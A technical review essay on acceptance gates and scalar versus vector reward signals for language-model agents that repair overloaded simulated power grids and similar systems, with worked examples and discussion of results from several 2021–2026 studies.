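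In the experiment, a language model controls a small simulated distribution grid that starts with overloaded lines. At each step the model proposes an action, such as a new setting for one device. A verifier applies the action to a copy of the simulator and computes the resulting power flows. The gate then compares the states before and after the action. If the gate accepts the action, the verifier applies it to the live grid. Otherwise the model proposes another action, with up to three proposals per step and eight steps per episode.

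The gate is part of the search for a repair, because accepting an action ends the search at that step and commits the grid to the result, while rejecting it lets the model try again. A gate can therefore do harm by accepting a mediocre repair too early.

As an example of the scalar projection trap, suppose lines A and B are 10 and 6 points over their limits, written (10, 6), and the model first proposes an action that leads to (2, 9). The total falls from 16 to 11, so a gate on the total accepts the action. From (2, 9), the only way to bring both lines within their limits is through (9, 3), where the total rises to 12, so the gate always rejects that step. If the gate had rejected the first action, the model might have proposed another that leads to (10, 0) and then to (0, 0).

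### States that the product order leaves unranked

The alternative gate compares violation vectors. The violation vector $v(s)$ lists how far each line is above its limit in state $s$, with zero for every line within its limit. Under the product order, a state $s'$ is at least as good as $s$ only if

$$v_i(s') \le v_i(s) \quad \text{for every line } i.$$

A gate based on this order rejects the move from (10, 6) to (2, 9), because B gets worse, and accepts the move to (10, 0).

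The product order leaves some pairs of states unranked. Zhou and colleagues use such a pair in their Proposition 1, which states that any score of states used as a gate accepts some moves that the product order rejects. Their two states, written as rounded overloads on lines A and B, are (20, 0) and (9, 9). The product-order gate rejects moves in both directions, because moving from the first to the second overloads B and moving back raises A's overload from 9 to 20.

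Let $f$ be any function that gives each state one number, where lower is better, and let the gate accept a move whenever the number does not rise. The gate accepts the move from (20, 0) to (9, 9) if $f(9,9) \le f(20,0)$ and otherwise accepts the move back, so it must accept at least one of the two. The move to (9, 9) lowers the total overload from 20 to 18 and the worst single overload from 20 to 9, so a gate based on either score accepts it. A gate whose score ranks states by the number of overloaded lines, and by total overload only to break ties, accepts the move back. Letting the score rise a little only adds to the moves the gate accepts.

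A gate that required a strict fall in the score would reject both moves if (9, 9) and (20, 0) had the same score. But (20, 0) is also unranked against (9, 8), so those two would need equal scores as well. Then (9, 9) and (9, 8) would have the same score, and the gate would reject a plain improvement from one to the other.

The proof correctly shows that a gate on a single score will accept some move that makes a line worse. Accepting that move violates the product order, but whether it prevents recovery depends on which actions are available afterwards. If (9, 9) is one step from safety and (20, 0) is three steps away, moving from (20, 0) to (9, 9) is a good decision. Only an experiment can show how often such moves leave a grid stuck.

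### Recoveries on the simulated grid

Zhou and colleagues generated 600 starting states and sorted them with a planner that simulates several steps ahead. Of these, 171 were trivial, 153 needed a single action, and in 252 the planner could not remove every violation. The remaining 24, which form the benchmark, needed several actions. The planner could repair all 24, so they are well suited to testing the irrecoverability claim.

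The first comparison used three of these states, with seven episodes for each state and gate. The second used all 24 states, with five episodes each.

| Gate accepts an action if | Recoveries from three states | Recoveries from all 24 states |
|---|---|---|
| always (no gate) | 1 of 21 | not reported |
| it completes the recovery | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| the total overload rises by no more than 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
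| it overloads no new line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| it passes the product order | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The gap between 9 and 21 comes from only two of the three states. In the easiest state, the gate on the total recovered the grid in all seven episodes. In the other two, it recovered the grid in at most two episodes and at most one, respectively, whatever the slack. The full benchmark is better evidence and shows a smaller gap, 80% against 100%. The difference remains statistically significant when each of the 24 states counts as a single observation (p = 0.004).

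More slack did not close the gap. With slack of 0, 5, 10 and 20%, the gate on the total recovered 5, 9, 7 and 7 of the 21 episodes. Slack can free a stuck grid. In the example above, 10% slack would let the grid move from (2, 9) to (9, 3). But slack also admits more poor proposals. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop from 9 to 7 to early proposals that lowered the total and left the grid stuck. That explanation seems incomplete, because a gate with less slack would accept those proposals too. The extra failures must have started with a proposal that raised the total by 5 to 10%, or with chance differences between runs.

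On this grid, most of the improvement in recovery came from knowing which lines were overloaded, not by how much. The product-order gate led to recovery in 24 more episodes than the gate on the total, and the gate that rejects only new overloads led to recovery in 17 more. Severity matters more for what happens before the grid recovers, because a gate that ignores it would let an overloaded line get much worse.

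Because the available settings are coarse, even the product-order gate lets the overload on an already overloaded line grow by 5% per step. Over eight steps, an overload of 10 points could in principle reach almost 15, although no new line can become overloaded.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the stuck grids were physically unrecoverable by starting the planner from a state in which the gate on the total had left a grid. The planner removed every violation, so the grid was still recoverable. This supports the irrecoverability claim for gates, but it does not show that the gate was the only cause. The planner searches for a repair, whereas the language model has to produce one within three proposals. A gate on the total would accept any single action that brought the total to zero, so if such an action existed, the model had failed to propose it.

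Four language models each recovered more episodes when partial repairs were accepted than when full recovery was required. On the grid, each model recovered 0 of 15 episodes under the full-recovery rule and all 15 under the product order, which accepts partial repairs. In CityLearn, a simulation of buildings with batteries, each recovered 5 of 15 under the full-recovery rule and between 10 and 15 under the product order. The CityLearn recovery tests did not include a gate on the total score, so they support accepting partial repairs but do not show that a vector is better than a scalar.

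### Scoring the change instead of the state

Proposition 1 covers scores that a gate computes for each state separately and then compares. A gate can also compute one number for the transition between two states. Take the largest increase on any line:

$$d(s, s') = \max_i \,\bigl[v_i(s') - v_i(s)\bigr]$$

No line has become worse if and only if $d \le 0$. A gate that accepts exactly the actions with $d \le 0$ therefore reproduces the product order exactly, using a single number.

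Moving from (20, 0) to (9, 9) changes line A by −11 and line B by +9, so the largest increase is $d = 9$. The reverse move changes them by +11 and −9, so $d = 11$. The gate rejects both moves. A gate that compares the two states' scores could not do this without also rejecting some improvements, because a move that raises the score always lowers it when reversed. In contrast, $d$ can be positive in both directions.

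Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues drew this distinction much earlier in optimisation research, in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (2003). Suppose each solution receives its own scores, and one solution must be no worse than another on any score exactly when it is at least as good on every objective. They proved that this requires at least as many scores as objectives. A number computed from a pair of solutions avoids this limit. One of their pairwise measures, applied to two single solutions, is the largest increase $d$.

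Zitzler and colleagues add that encoding every objective in one number also avoids the limit, but that number, like the packed meter reading, is a poor score.

So Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that no scalar projection gives a sound rule for accepting repairs holds for scores of states but not for scores of transitions. The verifier still needs the vector, because $d$ is computed from the overload on every line before and after the action. Once these overloads have been measured, the gate needs only one number per proposal.

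### Scores that lead back to safety

A score of single states can also guarantee recovery, if it measures how far the system is from safety instead of how bad its present violations are. The simplest such score is the least number of steps to recovery:

$$V(s) = 0 \text{ in the safe set}, \qquad V(s) = 1 + \min_a V(s_a) \text{ elsewhere},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $V$ is infinite if the system cannot recover. Control theorists call a score of this kind a cost-to-go. The round numbers in the seven-state grid are an example, with Normal as the target.

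Suppose a gate accepts an action only if it lowers $V$. Every recoverable state outside the safe set has at least one action that does this, and each accepted action lowers $V$ by at least one. A grid that starts three steps from safety therefore recovers after at most three accepted actions, if the agent proposes them. The gate also rejects any action that leads to a blackout, where $V$ is infinite.

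Proposition 1 applies to every score of states, including $V$. A gate on $V$ will therefore sometimes let a line get worse, but only when the grid has moved closer to recovery. A score can disagree with the product order and still lead the system to recovery every time, so the proposition alone cannot establish the irrecoverability claim.

Engineers use a related idea when a system has continuous states. A Lyapunov function is a score that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls as the controlled system moves. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, built one for systems that an unexpected disturbance has pushed outside their limits. At each moment, a controller plans $N$ steps ahead and computes

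$$h(x) = \min \left( \alpha_f\, \xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert \right).$$

Here $\xi_i$ lists the constraint violations planned for $i$ steps ahead, and $\lVert \xi_i \rVert$ is their overall size. The term $\xi_N$ measures how far the end of the plan is from a region where the controller already has a way to stay safe, and $\alpha_f$ is a large weight. The minimum is over all plans possible with the available controls.

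Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that with a plain sum of the planned violations, the controller always has an action to take, but it is unclear whether the system ever returns to safety. They therefore make the limits slightly stricter for states further ahead in the plan. When the controller replans one step later, the limits on the old plan's remaining states are looser, so that plan's violations shrink even if the controller finds no better plan. Together with the weight on the end of the plan, this makes $h$ fall until the system reaches a state with a violation-free plan.

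The guarantee requires an accurate model and a starting state that is not too far outside the limits. Computing $h$ also requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) replaces that calculation with a neural network's estimate of $h$, which takes much less computation while the system is running.

Finding a good score can be as hard as finding the repair. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) sought scores that lead to the goal by greedy descent in planning problems such as stacking blocks or routing vehicles. In greedy descent, a program always moves to a state with a lower score and never searches ahead. Such a score exists exactly when the problem is solvable, because the true distance to the goal is such a score. Deciding whether a score of this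 kind exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

Pereira and colleagues had a language model use small examples to write one scoring program for each of ten kinds of problem, so that each problem would not have to be solved separately. Greedy descent solved an average of 623 of 900 larger test problems with these programs, compared with 30 with a standard planning score. In 2,700 test runs of the new programs, greedy descent got stuck only once. The other failed runs ran out of time.

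One of their repairs removes a trap without replacing the single score with a vector. In a block-stacking problem, two blocks each sit where the other has to go. The first program gave this state a score of 4 and the state after lifting either block a score of 5, because it counted the obstruction only once a block had been lifted. Every move therefore looked like a step backwards. The corrected program counts the mutual obstruction from the start, so lifting a block lowers the score from 6 to 5.

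Greedy descent needed only a single score to choose its moves, but detailed descriptions of failures helped the language model correct the programs that computed the score. Whenever a program failed, Pereira and colleagues showed the model the state where the program got stuck and the scores of all the states reachable in one move. When they instead reported only which problem the program had failed to solve and how much searching it had done, greedy descent with the resulting programs solved 412 test problems.

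A program can also manage with an imperfect score if it looks further ahead whenever it gets stuck. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a method that moves to better-scoring states and, when no neighbouring state scores better, searches outwards until it finds one that does. If no state is a dead end, the method always reaches the goal. A gate could do the same by testing short sequences of actions on the simulator instead of single actions. From (2, 9), a gate that looked two steps ahead would find that (9, 3) leads to (0, 0). The search must still finish before the line disconnects.

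### When a line has to get worse first

The product-order gate can also block a recovery. Suppose a grid starts at (10, 1) and can recover only by moving to (5, 3) and then to (0, 0). The total falls from 11 to 8 to 0, so a gate on the total accepts both steps. The product-order gate rejects the first step because B's overload rises from 1 to 3. The 5% tolerance would allow a rise only to 1.05, so the grid stays at (10, 1) no matter how many repairs the agent proposes.

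The gate that rejects only new overloads would allow this recovery, because line B is already over its limit. It would fail if the grid started at (10, 0). To find out in advance which states the grid can recover from under a given gate, engineers can delete every transition that the gate rejects and then work backwards from the safe set as before. With only the routes described here, the grid can recover from (10, 1) but not (2, 9) under a gate on the total. It can recover from neither under the product-order gate, although that gate would have kept it from entering (2, 9).

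Rubik's cube is a problem of this kind. Korf (1982), in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, observed that every known strategy for the cube temporarily undoes solved parts. A gate that rejected every move that disturbed a solved part would rule out these strategies. Requiring each move to reduce the distance to the solution would work, but the only known way to compute that distance was exhaustive search.

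Korf solved the problem by requiring solved parts to be in place only at the end of a sequence. His program learned 238 sequences of up to 16 moves, each of which puts one more piece in place and restores all the earlier ones. A grid gate could accept a sequence in the same way, by comparing its final state with its starting state. But the intermediate states would still matter, because a line that passes its hard threshold halfway through the sequence disconnects regardless of the plan.

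Keeping the violations separate also leaves open whether to accept a move between unranked states. The product-order gate rejects all such moves, but accepting them is equally consistent with the order. Filter methods in numerical optimisation accept a new point unless some earlier point is at least as good in every respect. *A Brief History of Filter Methods* (Fletcher, Leyffer and Toint, 2006) describes them as an alternative to adding the objective and a penalty for violations into one score. Their filter compares two numbers, the objective and the total violation. The same rule applied to two line overloads would accept the move from (10, 1) to (5, 3), but also the move from (10, 6) to (2, 9).

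Filter methods can also get stuck, so they include a restoration phase that ignores the objective and only reduces the constraint violation until the method can continue. Fletcher and colleagues had hoped that filters would avoid a known fault of penalty scores, which can reject excellent steps very close to a solution. They then found an example in which an excellent step worsens both the objective and the violation, so the filter rejects it too. In numerical optimisation, a bad step wastes only computing time because the program can return to an earlier point. A grid operator often cannot undo a bad step, which is a reason to use a stricter acceptance test.

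The product-order gate could in principle cause a deadlock by blocking the only path to recovery. Zhou and colleagues found no such deadlock in 689 recoverable states where both line loadings and voltages were outside their limits. In each state, the devices could be adjusted in some order that the gate would accept at every step.

However, the sample comes from one small network, and a language model may not find an acceptable order even when one exists. Zhou and colleagues report that the product-order gate accepted no unsafe step on the two hardest of these states, but they do not report how often the grid recovered. Deadlocks may also be more common where operators can only move load from one line to another, as in the earlier switching examples. If both lines are over their limits, every such action relieves one by making the other worse.

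On those two states, every recovery that the single-score gates allowed passed through physically unsafe steps. In the worst case, a line at 212% of its limit rose to 282% before the grid recovered. If the line can carry the extra current for a few minutes, allowing the rise may save a grid that the stricter gate would leave overloaded. But if the line would disconnect, a recovery that succeeds in the simulator may fail in practice.

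One possible compromise is to set a tolerance for the largest increase. With a tolerance of 2 points, the gate would accept the move from (10, 1) to (5, 3) but still reject the move from (10, 6) to (2, 9), where B rises by 3. Other numbers would need a different tolerance. Repeated small increases can also add up unless the gate limits the total rise on each line.

### Changing the plan before a gate has to act

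A gate can only accept or reject the repairs proposed to it. In one CityLearn scenario, the product-order gate accepted every action from the language model Gemma-3-12B, but the system still did not recover because the model never reached the final action that other models found. Gating late can also prevent recovery, because by the time the gate rejects an action, the system may have no good alternative left.

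Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAYA*, tested this on a small quadrotor drone and a model racing car. The controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, trading off several tracking errors by fixed weights, and carries out the first step of each plan. Mahajan and colleagues added a neural network that predicts one number, the smallest safety margin the robot will have over a short period ahead. They then used this number in different ways:

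| Use of the predicted margin | Quadrotor runs survived | Car runs survived |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| To correct the chosen action afterwards | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| As a constraint on the plan | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| As a constraint, and to change the weights | 40.8% | 48.7% |

These figures come from 4,200 simulated runs per controller for the quadrotor and 3,000 for the car. Survival was low throughout because the tests included very slippery surfaces and wind too strong for any of the controllers. In the last row, a second learned component reduces the weight on less urgent goals as the margin shrinks. The quadrotor gives up accuracy in its sideways position to control its attitude, and the car gives up accuracy in position and speed to keep its heading.

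For the car, most of the benefit came from changing the weights, and the timing mattered. The survival rate was 48.7% when the weights depended on the situation and 44.8% when the recovery weights were always on. For the quadrotor, the two approaches had almost the same survival rate, but changing the weights only when needed reduced the position error by 27.5% on the runs that both completed. Changing the weights without constraining the plan raised the quadrotor's survival rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so the two changes worked best together.

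In one simulated flight, the margin triggered the constraint after 0.75 seconds, and the full controller had substantially changed its priorities by 0.85 seconds. Also at 0.85 seconds, the version that corrected actions afterwards first had no permitted correction that would satisfy the margin. That version crashed at 5.45 seconds, while the full controller completed the 14-second flight.

The difference was larger on a real 35-gram quadrotor. Mahajan and colleagues flew it in the wind from two fans, with either an attachment that changed its aerodynamics or the command to one motor reduced by 40%. The full controller completed all ten flights, although it touched the floor once and recovered. The version that corrected actions afterwards completed none of its ten, and two other controllers also completed none.

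Both versions had the same predicted margin and a full estimate of the robot's state, so the difference between them did not come from one having a vector and the other a scalar. When the late version tried to correct an action, it found no permitted correction in 93% of attempts with the attachment and 98% with the weakened motor, and splitting the margin into separate numbers at that point would not have increased the motors' thrust.

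## Learning to recover from a scalar training signal

How developers train a language model affects which repairs it proposes to a gate. If the model can observe the failure, a scalar training signal only has to be higher for better repairs and differ between attempts often enough for the model to improve.

### How GRPO learns from scores

Many recent experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models. It has four steps:

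1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a score.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one update can change the model.

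For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair an overloaded grid. One succeeds and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the success has an advantage of 1.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this grid. A reward that gives different repairs the same score can therefore stall learning, even if the model observes everything it needs.

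### When different rewards become the same signal

Developers with several rewards usually add them up before the third step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can lose information. Using an example with two attempts and two pass-or-fail checks, each worth 1, they compare GRPO with their method, GDPO, which calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages.

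| Total rewards of the two attempts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When GRPO compares two attempts and one passes neither check, the other gets the same credit whether it passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO keeps the size of the gap, then rescales the results across a whole batch of problems. *DVAO* (2026) describes the difference as GDPO combining advantages where GRPO combines rewards. Both methods give the learner a single number per attempt, its advantage, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proves that the two methods' advantages are proportional when there is only one reward.

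GDPO recovers only some of the information lost when rewards are added together. Suppose two attempts pass only the first check and a third passes only the second, so all three have a total reward of 1. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these attempts non-zero advantages. The advantages for each check are non-zero, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, but with equal weights they sum to zero for every attempt, as under GRPO. That may be appropriate if both checks matter equally.

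GDPO had a modest advantage over GRPO in tests. Liu and colleagues trained small language models to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and one for correct formatting. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a model twice the size. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which also preserves the gap between 0 and 2, produced a model that never formatted its answers correctly.

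In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers shorter than 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 2.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.2%, while GDPO cut it to 0.2% and lowered accuracy to 53.1%. Accuracy fell with both methods because brevity was easier to learn, and halving the weight on length changed little. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GDPO then reached 57.7% accuracy, with 12.3% of answers too long. A designer of grid repairs could similarly reward cheap repairs only if they end in the safe set.

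The benefit of GDPO also depends on the model. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on science questions and scored them on accuracy and formatting. GDPO beat plain summing by 45.0 to 41.4 on the first model, but the two methods differed by less than a point on the second (63.3 against 63.2) and third (68.0 against 68.7). The researchers' method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another that represents failure on any of them, and combines the policies' predictions as the model writes. It scored 62.7, 71.3 and 69.3 on the same three models. Much of the first model's improvement over GDPO was in formatting. On the harder of two question sets, correct formatting rose from 26% to 81%, and accuracy from 28% to 33%. PRISM keeps the rewards separate for longer than GDPO does, but each of its policies still learns from a single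 number.

### Rewarding partial repairs of the grid

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a more detailed reward helps a model learn to repair a grid. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on the nine hardest of their 24 multi-step states. The product-order gate screened the model's actions during training, and they then removed it to test the model alone.

They compared three rewards, all of which paid most for completing the recovery and penalised actions that the gate rejected. The rewards differed only in how they scored an accepted action that left some lines overloaded. The verdict reward paid 0.5 for any such action. The count reward paid the fraction of overloaded lines that the action cleared. The detailed reward used the overload on every line:

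$$\rho = 0.6\,\frac{\text{overload on cleared lines}}{\text{total overload}} + 0.3\,\frac{\text{reduction on other lines}}{\text{total overload}} - 0.3\,\min(1, w)$$

The overload on cleared lines and the total are the values before the action, and $w$ is the largest proportional increase on any line that stays overloaded. If lines A and B start 10 and 6 points over their limits, the three rewards are:

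| Overloads after the action | Verdict | Count | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| (10, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| (4, 6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| (10, 6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a flaw in the verdict reward, which gives the model points for doing nothing. Each step subtracts 0.05 and a completed recovery adds 1, but the model still receives 3.6 in total for eight idle steps and at most 3.35 for recovering in three.

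The shares of episodes that ended in recovery were:

| Training reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Detailed | 0.956 | 0.844 |
| Verdict | 0.889 | 0.733 |
| Count | 0.889 | 0.667 |

Without the gate, only the model trained with the detailed reward did better than the untrained model. The other two rewards improved recovery when the gate was present but worsened it when the gate was absent, probably because the model had come to depend on the gate to catch its mistakes.

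These differences are small given the size of the experiment. With nine states and five training runs, 0.844 is 38 recoveries out of 45, and the untrained rate is 35 out of 45. The 95% interval for the detailed reward, 0.71 to 0.92, includes the untrained rate. The untrained rate is also surprisingly high, since a larger model without a gate recovered in only 1 of 21 episodes in the earlier tests, although the settings differed.

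On 15 new states, the model trained with the detailed reward recovered 14 times without the gate, and the untrained model recovered 9 times. Zhou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result is some evidence that training taught the model to recover, but the comparison did not include the verdict and count rewards, so it does not establish that the extra detail was responsible.

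### Why a count can give the learner nothing to go on

Zhou and colleagues explain the weakness of the count reward with a proposition that it has at most $B+1$ values when $B$ lines are overloaded, since an action can clear anywhere from none to all of them. Actions that clear the same number of lines earn the same immediate reward, and reducing an overload without clearing it earns nothing. Suppose three attempts cut line A's overload from 10 to 8, 5 and 1 respectively. All three score 0, so comparing them at that step gives GRPO no learning signal. In their tests, the count reward was flat over 98% of the range of continuous actions.

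The proposition is correct for a reward that counts overloaded lines, but it doesn't apply to every scalar reward. Total overload is also a scalar, and it changes with every partial reduction. A flat reward is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because GRPO needs only differences in reward between attempts, not the reward's slope. The count differs when one attempt clears a line and another does not. Later rewards can also differ, since a line 1 point over its limit is usually easier to clear at the next step than one 8 points over.

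Total overload has a different weakness, which appears when a system has several kinds of constraint. Zhou and colleagues built two small artificial problems with two families of constraints each. In the first, one family had much larger numbers but the other was more urgent. In the second, clearing the larger family pushed the smaller one towards a limit from which it could not return. They trained policies with GRPO 16 times for each reward and problem, and recorded these recovery rates:

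| Training reward | Unequal sizes | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reduction in total severity | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Count | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Count, with a penalty for worsening a violation | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Suppose a line is 40 points over its limit and a battery is 10 points below its minimum charge. A reward based on the share of total severity removed gives 0.8 for fixing the line and 0.2 for fixing the battery. This favors fixing the line first, even if the battery needs fixing sooner. The detailed reward measures each family against its own total and gives 0.3 for fixing either. The total-severity reward worked as well as the others when the two families were equal, but began to fail when one was about four times larger than the other. In the CityLearn building simulation, the ratio between families was 286.

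The penalty for worsening a violation solved the problem with side effects but not the one with unequal sizes, so the two failures need different corrections. The study did not test a version of the total severity reward that rescales each family first, which might have closed much of the gap in the problem with unequal sizes.

The detailed reward that performed best in these comparisons is also a scalar, which a program calculates from measurements of every violation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reducing the violations to a scalar loses structure that training needs, but they tested only scalar rewards. Their results support using the separate measurements to design the reward, though they do not show that the learner needs to receive those measurements as separate rewards.

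A more detailed reward also does not solve the problem of delay. When Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on a larger CityLearn problem, an early action could drain a battery and cause violations many steps later. A vector reward at each step would have reflected those violations just as late. The model could learn from them only if training credited each action with the results of the whole run. With that change, a model trained on the violation count had as many violations as one trained on the detailed reward, but its battery violations were 14% more severe.

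### When the total improves and one goal gets worse

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) study cases in which training on a combined score improves some objectives while others decline, even though the score includes them all. In one case, a model was trained to summarise articles, and its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054. In another, a model's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

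Lu and Jiang tested nine established methods of combining objectives, and a new one of their own, on six datasets. For mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of those runs were on two closely related models, and the other used the plain weighted sum on the third model.

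Training can be unstable even with a single objective, so they also trained one of the affected models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 with the single objective and by 0.141 with the weighted sum, so most of the decline in the weighted-sum run came from training on the objectives together.

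Four of the nine established methods keep the objectives separate for longer by combining the directions in which each objective would change the model, instead of combining the rewards. All four still lost accuracy on the two affected models, and one of them, MGDA, had the largest drop of any method, at 0.42. This is fairly direct evidence that keeping the rewards separate is not enough.

Lu and Jiang trace the interference to a simple relation. If $r_m$ is one objective and $s$ is the combined score, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the average of $r_m$ by approximately

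$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s)\bigr].$$

The covariance is positive when attempts with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective. The expectation averages over problems.

Suppose half of a grid controller's attempts are thorough repairs, which score 0.6 for recovery and 0 for low cost, and the other half are minimal repairs, which score 0.4 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4. The covariance between recovery and the total is −0.04, so training makes the minimal repairs more common and recovery worse. Training improves recovery only if recovery has more than five times the weight of low cost, because the thorough repairs then have the higher total and the covariance becomes positive.

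The relation describes a single small step and does not explain every decline. In an instruction-following test, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended slightly below where it started. But accuracy in mathematics fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative, and so did coverage in the summaries. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially in models that rarely produce the best response before training. This might explain why models differ, but their analysis gives conditions under which training works well and does not predict which models will fail.

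Their remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance for each objective and raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On one of the affected models, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At that setting, the covariance for accuracy never reached its target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total weight. A schedule that increased the weight over time might have done nearly as well. COVER did not prevent the collapse in the summaries, and on a larger model only one of the targets tested gave a reliable improvement. Like the detailed grid reward, COVER uses separate measurements to produce a better single score.

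### Learning to recover from broken tools

Agents can learn some recovery skills from a reward that carries very little information about failures. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to handle customer-service tasks with unreliable software tools. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, up to a limit for each task. Some faulty calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and others returned plausible but incorrect data. In some tasks the agent could succeed by retrying the same tool, in others it had to switch tools, and in the rest it had no way to complete the task.

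The reward was a single number for the whole task. A completed task earned up to 1, with deductions for long or repetitive attempts. An incomplete task earned up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent had taken. The reward did not identify which tool had failed or the right response, although the agent also received the tools' error messages.

On 402 tasks the agent had not practised, training raised the success rate with faulty tools from 20.1% to 26.4%. When the agent had extra tools to switch to, the rate rose from 31.9% to 38.8%. Success with reliable tools stayed at about 64%. Each result comes from a single training run, but a second model improved similarly. The skill transferred only weakly, with gains of 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a separate tool-use benchmark.

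Ordinary GRPO alone did not produce these gains. The model trained this way succeeded on 23.0% of the larger set of tasks, compared with 23.2% for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues' full method used a variant of GRPO, introduced harder failures gradually, and gave the agent a written memory aid during practice. The aid listed alternative tools, estimates of how often tasks succeeded after each kind of error, and rules for when to retry, switch or give up. They added it because the untrained model rarely recovered by itself, which left too few successes to learn from. Partial credit served a similar purpose, since on 38% of the training tasks every attempt would have earned the same reward without it. They did not test each change separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

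The 6.3-point gain remained without the memory aid, so the model had learned something from training. But the untrained model did better still with the aid, succeeding 36.9% of the time. Training and the aid together reached 40.8%. For this agent, written information about failures at the time of action helped more than training on the scalar signal. The aid was most useful for explicit errors such as timeouts. When tools returned false data, the aid lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, but adding training raised the rate to 39.8%.

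When every route is blocked, an agent should stop and hand the task to a person. The agent did not learn this from the reward, which gave no extra credit for handing over and could even have favoured carrying on if further calls earned partial credit. The share of practice attempts in which the agent handed over the task rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible tasks entered the training, but the memory aid's rules also called for handing over, and the figure does not separate correct handovers from premature ones.

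Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might have encouraged agents to give up too early. A scalar reward could still include a term for stopping. The simulator determines which tasks are impossible, so a designer could reward agents for handing over those tasks and for completing the others. An agent that cannot yet tell possible tasks from impossible ones might give up too often, but it would have the same difficulty with a vector reward.

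## Vectors, constraints and priorities as control signals

Most of these training methods give the learner a single number per attempt. A designer can instead keep overload, cost and other concerns separate when the controller chooses an action. Several methods do this, and each requires something extra, such as more training, a model of the system or a well-chosen threshold.

### Separate forecasts and a rule for choosing

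Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a value for each action, which is the return they can expect after taking it. A multi-objective agent estimates a list of values for each action, one per objective, and chooses an action by applying a rule to these lists. Suppose relieving line A leads to expected future overloads of 2 points on A and 6 on B, while relieving line B leads to 5 on A and 4 on B. An agent that minimises the total overload relieves A (8 points against 9), while one that minimises the larger overload relieves B (5 points against 6).

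Operators can change the rule without changing the rewards. But each forecast depends on how the agent will behave later, so a forecast learned under the old rule may be wrong under the new one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) explains that if preferences may change, the agent has to learn every policy that could turn out to be best. Learning all of these policies takes more training than learning one.

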